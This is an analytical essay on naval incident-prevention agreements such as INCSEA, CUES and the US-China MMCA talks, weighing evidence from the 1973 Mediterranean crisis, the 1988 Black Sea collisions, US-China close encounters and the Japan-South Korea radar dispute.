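Winkler also complains, according to National Review (2019), that the consultations are vulnerable to politics and provide no direct channel between the two navies. He attributes this partly to the level at which the agreement was signed. INCSEA is an agreement between governments, while the MMCA binds only the two defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. A government-level agreement would probably help less than he hopes, since Weinberger still disrupted the 1985 INCSEA meeting and no review took place in 2014.

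Beijing suspended the MMCA talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The working group next met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, about 28 months after its previous meeting in December 2021 (The Washington Times, 2024). The talks now take place twice a year. In November 2025 the two sides discussed "typical cases" of encounters between their forces, according to a Chinese navy statement in The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. That sounds closer to INCSEA's review of particular incidents, although neither side published the cases.

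The US and Chinese militaries met twice in 2026, in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Press reports differ on which rules they reviewed in Shanghai. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays the South China Morning Post, names CUES. China's defence ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks under maritime military* (2026), instead names the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, from the 2014 memorandum. The Chinese navy also named these rules in its statements on both meetings.

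U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) named no rules after the May meeting, saying only that operators discussed how to reduce unsafe encounters. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *與川習會同時！中美在上海舉行海上軍事安全會議 商定明年還見* (2026) summarises the command's November release in similar terms. The memorandum is therefore the better-supported answer, based on the Chinese military's account. The memorandum draws on CUES, which makes the mix-up easy to understand.

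After the May meeting, the Chinese navy also restated its opposition to American "close-in reconnaissance". Under INCSEA, each side accepted that the other would watch it, and complained about how the watching was done. China objects to being watched at all, so video of a near miss cannot resolve its complaint.

Publicity makes it even harder to settle incidents privately. Winkler observes that commanders now tend to learn of alleged misconduct by their own units from social media, and he doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying once the footage was public. The Americans therefore have to choose between using their best evidence to embarrass Beijing and using it to seek a quiet admission at the next MMCA meeting, which is much less likely once the video has been released.

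### Suspending talks to apply pressure

Governments suspend safety talks because the other side values them. Carrying on after a killing can look like indifference, and the meetings are easier to give up than trade or an embassy. Suspension may also suit a government that wants the other side's patrols to stop. If American crews feel less safe near China's coast, Washington has another reason to keep them away. Redden and Saunders found that Chinese leaders tended to consider the risk of escalation manageable.

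The opposing argument is that the side that walks out loses the protection too. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* argued that linking the talks to Nicholson's death had gained nothing and deprived the US Navy of something of proven value. The Navy itself had objected to Weinberger's decision.

The record since 2022 supports this second view. Beijing's suspension of the MMCA talks showed its anger over Taiwan but did not stop American surveillance flights. When the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of large numbers of risky intercepts in autumn 2023, the working group that would normally have discussed them was not meeting. A government can protest by cutting back the hospitality while keeping the meeting, as the Americans did in 1980, provided the other side still turns up.

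### No one to complain to under CUES

CUES provides no forum where a navy can bring a complaint, and Winkler's account of its origins suggests why. In 1994 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium considered a region-wide incidents agreement but dropped it because members saw too many drawbacks. They kept the idea of ship-to-ship signals, and in 2000 a working group produced a first version of the code.

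If a ship aims its fire-control radar at another in breach of CUES, the other navy has to use whatever channel it already has with the offender. The United States can take a Chinese case to the MMCA. A navy without such an arrangement can protest through diplomats or go to the press. The symposium meets only every two years, and a complaint there would reach some twenty other navies. An admiral would find it far harder to admit in that setting that his pilot was at fault than the Soviet admiral in Schoette's account did in a closed room.

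## What happened between the US and Soviet navies after 1972

Incidents between American and Soviet forces fell from about 100 a year before INCSEA to about 40 a year two years after it took effect. Pedrozo gives these figures in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China.

### What the counts can show

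Other accounts agree that incidents fell, but mostly in general terms. Political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones titled his 1985 study of INCSEA in *International Security* "A Quiet Success for Arms Control". Winkler wrote that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". John Warner, who signed the agreement, later credited it with "greatly lessening" the number of incidents, in a foreword quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018).

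Like Lehman, Warner and Winkler had a stake in the agreement. Warner had negotiated it, and Winkler worked on INCSEA business as a naval reservist. All three were well placed to notice a change, but their accounts cannot establish how large it was.

The figures of 100 and 40 are uncertain. Pedrozo does not say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one, which could be anything from a collision to a searchlight shone on a bridge. He also cites McVadon's article for the Walker collisions but dates them to May 1968, a year too late. Whether the error is Pedrozo's or McVadon's, it is a reason to treat the other figures from the same article as rough.

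If these figures are roughly right, the fall was too large to be luck. A count that averages 100 a year would normally vary by about ten either way if the incidents were independent. But how navies counted incidents may have changed. After 1972 American captains had a list of forbidden acts and a procedure for reporting them, so they may have reported minor breaches that they would once have ignored. In that case, conduct improved by more than 60%. If instead the earlier count included every unwelcome approach and the later one only breaches of INCSEA, conduct improved by less than 60%.

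### The Mediterranean in October 1973

INCSEA was less than 17 months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union was arming the Arab states and the United States was arming Israel, and both sent more ships to the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo counts nearly 150 American and Soviet warships there. On 25 October the United States put its forces on worldwide alert because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene in Egypt.

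Both commanders had reasons to fire early. Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, who led the American fleet, said ten years later that if he had detected preparations for a Soviet strike, he would have had no time to consult Washington, according to The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012). He planned to use whatever survived the first exchange to sink every Soviet naval vessel left in the Mediterranean. The Soviet commander, Admiral Yevgeny Volobuyev, had no air cover, so he planned to hit the American carriers before they could launch their aircraft if fighting looked unavoidable. Swinging a missile launcher round for amusement was therefore especially dangerous during this confrontation.

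Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred between the two navies, and gives INCSEA part of the credit. So the navies seem to have followed the rules for avoiding collisions when it mattered most. His report is weaker evidence that they obeyed the ban on aiming weapons, because a crew can point a launcher at a carrier for an hour without causing what an admiral would call a serious incident. Volobuyev's plan also did not require him to break the rules in advance, because he needed to know where the carriers were, and INCSEA allows one ship to follow another.

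The Soviets misled others about where their ships were going. Under the Montreux Convention of 1936, the Soviet Union had to give Turkey eight days' notice before sending a warship through the straits from the Black Sea. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004) describes how the Soviets filed contingency declarations so that they could send ships at once in a crisis. On 11 October, a group of warships that had declared a port visit to Italy passed through the straits and joined the Soviet squadron instead. An American officer who had relied on the declaration would have expected those ships in an Italian harbour. This broke no INCSEA rules, because the agreement does not require ships to declare a destination.

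Goldstein and Zhukov used Russian memoirs, interviews and the unpublished journal of Captain Yevgeny Semenov, the Soviet squadron's chief of staff. They conclude that the squadron was on the verge of intervening and much more willing to fight than earlier scholars had thought. The absence of incidents is more impressive given that the Soviet crews were concerned with more than displaying their presence. But their good conduct is also harder to interpret, because a navy planning to attack could follow the rules until it opened fire.

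James Schlesinger, the US Secretary of Defense, later asked how a battle would have gone. The CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* (1974) assumed that the fighting would have stayed local and non-nuclear and not led to a general war, because the problem would have been almost impossible to study otherwise. Neither admiral could have counted on those assumptions, and fear of a wider war may have restrained their crews as much as INCSEA did. The agreement held through its hardest early test, but this one case cannot show that the fleets would have clashed without it.

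### The Black Sea in 1986 and 1988

INCSEA does not cover territorial seas, where American and Soviet ships collided. Foreign ships may pass through another country's territorial sea if they do not threaten its peace or security, a right known as innocent passage. In 1983 the Soviet Union issued rules that allowed foreign warships to use this right only in designated parts of the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan. It designated none in the Black Sea. The United States replied that a coastal state could not restrict warships to areas it chose.

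The State Department later found that the Russian text of Article 22 of the 1982 law of the sea convention let the coastal state regulate passage whenever it considered this necessary, while the English text did not. The two governments could therefore have read the same article in good faith and reached opposite conclusions.

The United States sent warships into such waters partly to preserve its legal claim. Customary international law develops from what states do, so if foreign navies had stayed away from the Crimean coast, their absence could have become evidence that they had no right to be there. Aceves (1993), who studied these operations in the Black Sea, traces the informal American programme behind them to the years after the Second World War.

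On 13 March 1986 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed west along southern Crimea, coming within six nautical miles of the shore. They spent two hours and 21 minutes in Soviet waters. A Soviet frigate and two border guard vessels confronted them but did not touch them. Moscow called the voyage defiant and provocative, while Washington called it a proper exercise of the right of innocent passage. A map in *Izvestia* showed the Americans moving along the coast without turning towards a port, as ships in ordinary passage would. But they had gone there to make a legal point, so Moscow was right to see a purpose beyond getting from one place to another.

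Later that year, at a Defence Council meeting, the new head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, told Mikhail Gorbachev and other leaders that there were several ways to drive out intruding warships, including bumping them. When the Yorktown and the Caron returned on 12 February 1988, Chernavin ordered the Black Sea Fleet to curb their passage.

At 9:56 that morning the frigate Bezzavetny called the cruiser Yorktown on radio channel 16 and told it to leave Soviet waters or "our ship is going to strike on yours". About seven minutes later the frigate steered into the Yorktown's side, damaging two canisters for Harpoon anti-ship missiles and losing one of its own anchors. A second frigate scraped the paint of the destroyer Caron, which was about four times its size. Both American ships held their course, and the Caron left Soviet waters at 11:50.

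Extending INCSEA to these waters would not have prevented the collisions, because Chernavin wanted the contact that the agreement is designed to prevent. A complaint to the Soviet naval attaché would have gone to the same navy that had ordered that contact. INCSEA's signals help a captain find out what another ship is about to do, but the Bezzavetny's crew had already told the Yorktown in English what their ship would do. The warning probably made the collision less dangerous, because the Americans could expect a shove and had less reason to mistake it for the start of an attack.

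Washington and Moscow settled the legal dispute in a joint statement of September 1989, the Uniform Interpretation of the Rules of International Law Governing Innocent Passage. They agreed that all warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. A coastal state may require ships to use particular lanes where safe navigation requires it, but ships may still pass where it has designated none. If its officials doubt that a passage is innocent, they must tell the ship why and give its captain a chance to explain his intentions or correct his conduct. INCSEA had required only that the two navies change how they handled their ships, but settling the Black Sea dispute also required the Soviet government to give up a claim about where foreign warships could go.

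### Russian close passes since 2014

Most of the well-documented close encounters since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 involve aircraft. Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute details several, and Winkler mentions another.

| Date | What happened | How INCSEA applies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Two Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic | Pilots must be cautious near ships and may not simulate attacks |
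| Spring 2016 | An Su-27 fighter did a barrel roll around an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft | The ban on aerobatics covers flying over ships, so only the duty of caution clearly applies |
| February 2017 | An Su-24 passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and over 500 knots | As for the Donald Cook |
| November 2017 | An Su-30 fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8A patrol aircraft over the Black Sea | Pilots must be cautious near other aircraft |

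If the Su-24's pilot had turned towards the Porter at his closest point, the ship's gunners would have had less than a second to react. So they had to judge his intent while he was still some distance away and might have been starting an attack.

American and Russian officers met for an annual review at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, five months after the pass at the Porter and four months before the encounter with the P-8A. Either the Russian navy no longer responded to complaints as Lehman said the Soviets had, or it could not control pilots who served under other commands.

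Winkler called the encounters of spring 2016 "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old accord. But close contact between NATO and Russian forces has become common. *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas*, by the military analysts Ralph Clem and Ray Finch in War on the Rocks, counts about 2,900 occasions between January 2013 and December 2020 when missions brought the two sides close together. The three-year average rose by more than 60% over the period.

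Most of those 2,900 events were not breaches of any agreement. About 85% were air intercepts, in which fighters take off to identify or escort a foreign aircraft, and the count includes each launch of fighters even if everyone flew safely. The analysts left out scheduled exercises, estimated some years from incomplete reports, and found detailed accounts of only about a fifth of the cases. They believe their total is, if anything, too low. Judging by their figures, most surveillance flights draw no fighters. Russian sources counted more than 2,600 foreign intelligence missions near Russia's borders in 2019 and 2020, while Russian fighters took off to meet aircraft 491 times.

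Global Zero (2018), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, made its own selection and analysed 331 incidents between Russia and the West up to 2017, of which 142 were air intercepts. Clem and Finch's total is almost nine times as large, although the two studies cover overlapping years. The rise from 40 incidents a year in the 1970s to roughly 360 a year in Clem and Finch's count therefore does not show that INCSEA has stopped working. The later figure covers all of NATO and consists mainly of routine intercepts.

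The dispute that led to the 1988 collisions has recurred elsewhere. War on the Rocks reports that a Russian destroyer threatened to ram the USS John S. McCain while the American ship was challenging a maritime claim in the Sea of Japan. In June 2021 Russian forces threatened to fire on a British destroyer, HMS Defender, near Crimea. More than 20 aircraft shadowed the ship, and coast guard vessels tried to push it off course. Russia said the Defender had violated its territory, which Britain denied. Clearer signals would not have resolved the underlying dispute in either case.

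In early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkey closed the straits to warships. American ships have since had little chance to meet Russian ones in the Black Sea, although a Russian fighter collided with an American drone there in 2023. If ship-to-ship incidents in the Black Sea have fallen since 2022, the absence of American ships is a better explanation than improved Russian conduct.

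### Did INCSEA cause the decline?

Winkler's 1996 paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the fall in incidents after 1972 to both navies' willingness to abide by the agreement. The timing fits this explanation, but other things changed in the same years.

Moss, following Winkler, blames the incidents of the 1960s on the growth of the Soviet navy, the war in Vietnam and how close the two sides' ships came to each other. The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, during the two years when incidents reportedly fell from 100 to 40. Fewer encounters in the Western Pacific would have meant fewer incidents there even if every captain had behaved as before.

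Incidents had also fallen once without an agreement. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, before the Soviets had accepted talks, and attribute it partly to American expressions of concern. Incidents rose again in 1970, beginning with a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 vessels. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* dates two serious collisions with American destroyers to April 1970 and October 1971. Governments tend to negotiate about safety after a bad spell, which often ends by itself, so there would probably have been some improvement after 1972 even without an agreement.

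The deadliest period had ended even earlier. By one account that Redden and Saunders cite, more than 200 American airmen died in encounters with Soviet forces between 1945 and 1960. Air incidents became less severe after the United States stopped flying over Soviet territory and began using satellites, neither of which required the two militaries to agree on how to behave.

Détente, the easing of tension between the two governments in the early 1970s, is the most obvious rival explanation for the decline in incidents, but it is a weak explanation for the later record. It may have helped the agreement get started. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed a statement of principles about mutual restraint at the same summit as INCSEA. But if better relations had produced the whole decline, incidents should have returned to their old level when relations collapsed after the invasion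 of Afghanistan. The Americans did allege a burst of violations against the USS Harlan County in 1980. In 1985, however, when relations were very poor, Lehman still described incidents as far below their 1960s level.

Soviet officers were also gaining experience, and the young missile-ship commanders who worried a senior captain in 1971 would have learned a good deal by 1980. But experience should have reduced incidents gradually, and the reported fall took two years. Experience also explains a fall in collisions better than a fall in deliberate harassment, since a skilled captain can aim his guns at a carrier as easily as an unskilled one.

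The remaining explanation, changed orders, is partly a rival to INCSEA and partly the way it works. The agreement obliges each government to instruct its commanders, so new orders would be expected if it was effective. But Soviet leaders could also have told their captains to behave for other reasons. The clearest evidence that INCSEA mattered is that Soviet ships stopped harassing the Korean airliner search in 1983 after the Americans complained. Relations were bad at the time, and the captains had little time to gain experience between the complaint and the response. But the Soviets may have responded mainly to American anger, and the account comes from the American side.

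Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, gave Winkler a different explanation of why the Soviet navy followed the rules. In the 1960s it could not expect to win a conventional war against the US Navy, and it sought credibility by harassing American ships. INCSEA gave it the same credibility with less risk, because the agreement made the Americans treat it as an equal. If Kime was right, Soviet admirals may have valued this status more than the agreement's ban on searchlights. His account might also help explain why the agreement restrained Russian pilots less after 2014, when meeting American admirals may have brought little extra prestige.

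On this evidence, INCSEA probably reduced harassment, but it is unclear how much of the 60% drop it caused. British records might help answer this, because Britain had no such agreement with Moscow until 1986, yet its ships met the same Soviet navy during the same détente. If Soviet harassment of British ships fell just as sharply after 1972, détente, experience or a general change of orders would be a better explanation than INCSEA. The case for INCSEA would be much stronger if harassment fell only for the Americans.

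### Whether safer rules encourage harassment

Critics of safety codes worry that the codes may encourage the behaviour they make less dangerous. A pilot who expects a ship's crew to hold their fire can fly closer to the ship and more often. This would leave both sides worse off only if the number of passes rose by a larger factor than the danger of each pass fell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots make 100 passes a year and that each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a fight. A code that cuts the chance to 1 in 40,000 does harm only if it leads to more than 400 passes a year.

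Lower risk can also make harassment less useful. Redden and Saunders explain Chinese harassment of American ships with Schelling's idea of the "threat that leaves something to chance". One side creates a risk of an accident that neither fully controls, hoping the other will leave first. If a code makes that accident unlikely, the threat is much weaker, and a government has less reason to use harassment to drive ships away. However, pilots who make low passes out of boredom may enjoy them more when the risk is lower.

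The reported fall in incidents in the 1970s suggests that INCSEA did not set off a surge of harassment. The collisions of 1988 are better evidence for the critics, because the Soviet navy used a clear radio warning to make a deliberate collision less likely to start a fight. The close passes by Russian aircraft at the Donald Cook and the Porter could support either side. The pilots may have flown so close because they trusted American crews not to shoot, but they could have learned to expect this from the crews' long record of holding their fire, even without an agreement.

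## What has happened in the Western Pacific since 2014

Navies began practising CUES within weeks of adopting it. American ships rehearsed the code with a Japanese ship, and *Incident Prevention and Mitigation in the Asia Pacific Littorals* (Ong-Webb, Koh and Miranda, 2017) records a drill between Chinese and Indonesian vessels in June 2014. It was less clear whether American and Chinese crews would use the code with each other.

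### American and Chinese crews on the radio

On 23 February 2015 the USS Fort Worth, a small American warship designed for coastal waters, met the Chinese frigate Hengshui in the South China Sea. According to Dempsey (2015), in *USS Fort Worth Conducts Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea*, both ships were on routine operations when the crews saw a chance to practise, and they used CUES to signal their manoeuvres. The American crew had trained for this in San Diego for months. Because both captains wanted the rehearsal, it is weak evidence of how they would behave if one of them wanted the other to leave.

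The Fort Worth's patrol that May was a better test because it took the ship near the Spratly Islands, which China, the Philippines, Vietnam and others claim. China was building artificial islands there. Admiral Michelle Howard, then the US Navy's second most senior officer, told reporters that the Fort Worth had met a Chinese warship and that both ships had used CUES, according to The Japan Times' *U.S., China ships unplanned encounter* (2015). U.S. Pacific Command's *US Vice Chief of Naval Operations Urges Code for Unplanned Encounters* (2015) adds that she considered CUES a success.

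A Chinese account of the same patrol describes a less friendly encounter. CCAS's *China-South China Sea* relays a report by the Sina Military Network, a Chinese news site, that the frigate Yancheng followed the Fort Worth on 11 May. The American crew radioed that they were in international waters, but the Chinese crew ignored the message and kept following. Howard may have meant a different encounter, since the patrol lasted a week. Even if she meant this one, the accounts are largely compatible, because CUES does not forbid shadowing and two crews can exchange courses and speeds correctly while one of them refuses to discuss whose water it is.

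Radio contact between the American and Chinese navies seems to have stayed polite for several years. The Diplomat's *New Video Shows Moment of Near Collision Between US and Chinese Warship* (2018) describes the crews' exchanges since October 2015 as professional and occasionally cordial, even though the destroyer USS Lassen had sailed close to China's artificial islands that month. In Marine Link's *Despite Agreements, U.S.-China Naval Risks Linger* (2015), an unnamed American officer with recent experience in the area described "a professionalism that we didn't see before".

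American officials also argued in October 2015 that CUES and related agreements had helped prevent a repeat of two severe incidents. These were the near miss with the USS Cowpens in December 2013 and a Chinese fighter's pass within 30 feet of an American patrol aircraft in August 2014. This is weak evidence because the fighter's pass came four months after the navies adopted CUES, which deals mainly with ships, and the quiet period since the pass had lasted only 14 months.

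*Crisis Avoidance* (Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023), a study of maritime incidents in the Asia-Pacific, notes a lack of data on the scale of the problem. It reports that most military encounters in the region between 2010 and 2022 were between American and Chinese forces, but an encounter can be safe. American and allied ships pass through the Taiwan Strait about once a month, according to The Maritime Executive's *Canadian Navy Carries Out Taiwan Strait Transit, Angering China's Military*, which gives a rough idea of how often they might meet Chinese forces there. Governments tend to publicise the alarming voyages, so the published cases cannot be used to estimate what share of encounters go wrong.

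### The Decatur and the Chung-Hoon

On 30 September 2018, the American destroyer USS Decatur spent ten hours near the Spratlys on a freedom of navigation operation, a voyage meant to challenge a maritime claim that Washington considers excessive. It passed within 12 nautical miles of two reefs where China has built artificial islands. Ian Storey, writing for ISEAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, notes that Chinese warships had previously only followed American ships on such voyages and radioed warnings. This time the Chinese destroyer Lanzhou tried to cut across the Decatur's bow and came within 45 yards (41 metres). The Decatur turned to avoid a collision.

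Power and Wong obtained a British defence ministry document that records the radio exchange between the USS Decatur and a Chinese warship, and reported it in *Exclusive details and footage emerge of near collision between warships*. The Chinese crew warned the Decatur that it was on a dangerous course and would "suffer consequences" if it did not change course. The American crew answered, "We are conducting innocent passage." The Diplomat called the Chinese message the strongest such warning to become public since October 2015.

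The two governments hardly disagreed about what the ships had done. The US Pacific Fleet called the manoeuvre unsafe and unprofessional. According to SpaceWar, China's defence ministry said that the Decatur had entered the area "without permission" and that the Lanzhou had acted lawfully in checking it and warning it to leave. By invoking the right of innocent passage, which a ship needs only inside a territorial sea, the United States accepted that the reef had one, without accepting that it was China's. The crews differed over whether a warship must ask before entering, which a chart of the ships' tracks could not have settled. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled that question between themselves in a 1989 statement, but China was not a party to it.

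It was also unclear whether CUES applied. In 2015 some experts were unsure whether the code covered all waters or only those that both sides recognised as international. A Pentagon spokesman told Marine Link that it applied "regardless of any territorial claims". China's defence ministry declined to comment. An American officer could therefore say that the Lanzhou had broken the code while a Chinese officer said that the ship was policing Chinese waters, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

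On 3 June 2023, the American destroyer USS Chung-Hoon was sailing north through the Taiwan Strait with the Canadian frigate HMCS Montreal. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM Statement on Unsafe Maritime Interaction* (2023), a Chinese destroyer overtook the Chung-Hoon on its port side and crossed its bow at 150 yards (137 metres). The Chung-Hoon held its course and slowed to 10 knots. Even at that speed, it would have covered 150 yards in about 27 seconds. The Chinese ship then crossed back at 2,000 yards.

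Canadian journalists aboard the frigate Montreal watched a Chinese warship nearly hit a US destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. In Global News' *China warship nearly hits US destroyer Taiwan Strait*, the frigate's captain, Paul Mountford, says the Chinese crew radioed the Americans to move or there would be a collision. The Americans asked the Chinese ship to stay clear. Mountford took the Chinese call as proof that the close pass was intentional. A Chinese warship also came within 1,000 yards of the Montreal, but he considered that approach safe.

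The journalists report that the Chung-Hoon changed course as well as slowing, while the American statement says it kept its course. The difference barely affects who was to blame. Under the COLREGs, an overtaking ship must keep clear, and the ship ahead may manoeuvre if the other fails to do so. Bonnie Glaser, a China expert at the German Marshall Fund, said the Chinese manoeuvre broke these rules, according to Air Force Times' *China's defense minister defends country's response to provocation* (2023). She was right if the American account of the overtaking is accurate.

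China's public reply criticised the voyage rather than addressing the manoeuvre. Its military accused the United States and Canada of "deliberately provoking risk" (Hesson, *Chinese Warship Passed in Unsafe Manner Near US Destroyer in Taiwan Strait*, 2023). General Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, took questions at a security conference in Singapore the next day. He said that China already had codes with many countries to prevent unnecessary danger, but that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away (Breaking Defense, *'Mind your own business'*, 2023).

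The Canadian footage could show how close the ships came, but not whether they had a right to be there. The Chinese crew had told both ships that they were entering Chinese territory, while Mountford regarded the strait as international waters. The Americans could therefore document a dangerous pass without persuading Beijing that the Chinese captain had done anything wrong. China could not use the footage to prove that the voyage was a provocation, because two ships sailing north look the same whatever the purpose of their voyage.

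In 1967 officers aboard the Walker had to guess at Soviet intent. The crews of the Lanzhou and of the destroyer that met the Chung-Hoon gave spoken warnings, as the Bezzavetny's crew had before ramming the Yorktown in 1988, so the American captains did not have to guess whether the other ship had misjudged the distance. The warnings may have helped them avoid a collision, but did not make the Chinese captains keep further away.

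### The radar dispute between Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are American allies and members of the symposium that adopted CUES, but they spent more than five years arguing over whether a South Korean warship had aimed its fire-control radar at a Japanese aircraft.

On 20 December 2018, a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft flew near a South Korean destroyer off the Noto Peninsula, on the west coast of Japan. In *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2018), the Japan Ministry of Defense analysed the frequency and strength of the radar waves that reached the aircraft and concluded that fire-control radar had hit it several times, continuously over a certain period.

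South Korea said that its crew had been using search radar while looking for a North Korean boat adrift. It said the crew had watched the aircraft with an optical camera attached to the fire-control radar, which was not transmitting. Park reports this explanation in *S. Korea's defense ministry reiterate fire-control radar was never used*, for the South Korean broadcaster Arirang. Seoul also accused the Japanese pilot of flying threateningly low and demanded an apology.

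The camera makes the case harder to judge. If it is fixed to the radar, pointing the camera at an aircraft also points the radar at it. A photograph of the antenna facing the P-1 would then fit both accounts, and only a record of the radar's emissions could show which is correct. CUES does not resolve the ambiguity, because it advises captains against "aiming" fire-control radar, which, read literally, could include pointing a radar that is switched off.

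To try to prove Japan's case, its Ministry of Defense converted signals from a search radar and a fire-control radar into audio and released the recordings. The ministry's reference material explains the difference (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2019). A search radar rotates, so an aircraft detects a pulse each time the beam sweeps past. A fire-control radar stays pointed at its target, so the aircraft detects a strong, continuous signal.

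South Korea's defence ministry answered that these were just mechanical sounds. The Diplomat's *Japan Releases Audio of Alleged Radar Lock-On Incident With South Korean Warship* (2019) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that nobody could use them to verify the date, angle or characteristics of the waves. Seoul also complained that Japan had processed the audio and had supplied no system log to show where it came from, according to Park in *S. Korea's defense ministry posts its official statement on recent radar issue*. These objections are fair because, although the sound could be what Japan said it was, listeners had to take Japan's word for it.

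Japan's Ministry of Defense later conceded in a statement that an objective finding required data from both sides. Japan's recordings would have to match the capabilities of the destroyer's radar and the log of when the crew had used it. On 14 January 2019 Japan proposed that each side show the other its data, and South Korea refused. Japan then ended the consultations, and South Korea expressed regret that it had done so. Both militaries had good reason to guard this information, because a raw recording reveals what a patrol aircraft can detect, and the details of a fire-control radar would help an enemy jam it.

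Radio did not help either. According to *S. Korea's Ministry of National Defense releases video responding to Japan's claims*, another Arirang report, Seoul said loud noise had made the Japanese aircraft's calls extremely unclear. Seoul also argued that the pilots could see the ship's guns were not pointed at them and knew it did not intend to attack. But fire-control radar can guide missiles as well as guns, so the position of the guns would not have reassured a pilot who believed the radar was tracking him.

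The two governments eventually settled the dispute without agreeing on what had happened. In 2023 a South Korean defence official said both sides would keep their positions and work on preventing another incident, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 4 Years of Korea-Japan Patrol Plane Conflict*. The newspaper attributed this to a decision by President Yoon Suk-yeol and Prime Minister Kishida Fumio to repair relations. On 1 June 2024 the two defence ministers announced that their navies had drawn up a document on how their ships, aircraft and headquarters would communicate. The announcement, published as *Joint Press Statement by Minister of Defense of Japan* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2024), also provides for regular reviews of how the navies implement the document.

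When a reporter asked whether the facts of the patrol aircraft dispute with South Korea would remain unexplained, Japanese Defense Minister Kihara Minoru replied that neither side had changed its claims, but that another incident could have irreversible consequences (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara in Singapore*, 2024). He named compliance with CUES as part of the settlement. The Asia Business Daily's *Resolution of Korea-Japan Patrol Aircraft Conflict* adds that the navies agreed to keep a safe distance between warships and patrol aircraft.

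The settlement gave Japan and South Korea something similar to the reviews held under INCSEA, which CUES does not provide for. It also shows how much such an arrangement depends on politics. The navies had a strong interest in safety throughout, but defence ties had been "essentially on ice since 2018", according to CSIS's *South Korea and Japan Cement Bilateral Security Ties*, until the two countries' leaders decided they wanted better relations.

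In December 2025 Japan complained about Chinese fighters' use of radar. This charge is even harder to prove than the one against the destroyer, because a modern fighter usually searches for other aircraft and guides weapons with the same radar. The crew detecting the radar has to tell the two uses apart by the pattern of the signal. A government can always answer that its pilot was only searching, and Japan could refute that only by revealing what its receivers had recorded. Kihara and his Chinese counterpart had agreed in June 2024 to run their defence hotline reliably, but neither military is likely to share radar data over it.

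### Coast guards and fishing boats

Many of the worst clashes in the South China Sea fall outside CUES, because the code covers only naval ships and aircraft. In May 2014, a month after the vote at Qingdao, Chinese vessels rammed smaller Vietnamese boats and fired water cannon at them near a Chinese oil rig by the disputed Paracel Islands. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Coast Guard Vessel Hits Philippine Supply Boat in Spratly Islands* relays a Philippine Coast Guard report of a similar clash, in which neither vessel was a naval ship.

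Howard said in 2015 that CUES should make incidents such as the harassment of the USNS Impeccable less likely. Five Chinese vessels had obstructed that American surveillance ship south of Hainan in March 2009. *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* (Zlomek, 2021) lists them as two fishing boats, two law-enforcement vessels and one naval intelligence ship. CUES would therefore have applied only to the naval ship, and a Chinese commander could have repeated the operation without breaching the code by leaving that ship out.

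Zlomek, a captain in the US Coast Guard, argues that the China Coast Guard is now officially a military service. By his count, it has about 130 ships of more than 1,000 tons. The largest two displace over 10,000 tons, making them larger than an American destroyer, and each carries a 76-millimetre gun. An officer who meets one at close range has much the same reason to worry as if it were a navy warship.

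China recruits a maritime militia from its fishing fleet, and Ong-Webb and colleagues cite reports that some of these boats carry advanced radar and communications equipment. A trawler in a warship's path may therefore be fishing, reporting the warship's position or blocking the warship on orders. The US Navy's standing rules are probably different for fishing boats and warships. Ong-Webb and colleagues also cite an analyst who believes that China uses the militia to make it harder for other navies to respond. A skipper who isn't covered by the code doesn't have to know its vocabulary, so his silence on the radio is even weaker evidence of intent than a naval crew's.

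In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised to develop rules for encounters between their coast guards, but the rules still did not exist six years later. Zlomek thinks the two countries do not need a new text, because their 2014 memorandum covers "military vessels", not only naval ones. China said in 2015 that the existing rules did not cover its coast guard, which was then nominally civilian, but in 2018 it placed the service under the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The memorandum also lets other agencies adopt its rules with written consent, and the US Coast Guard already follows them voluntarily in the region.

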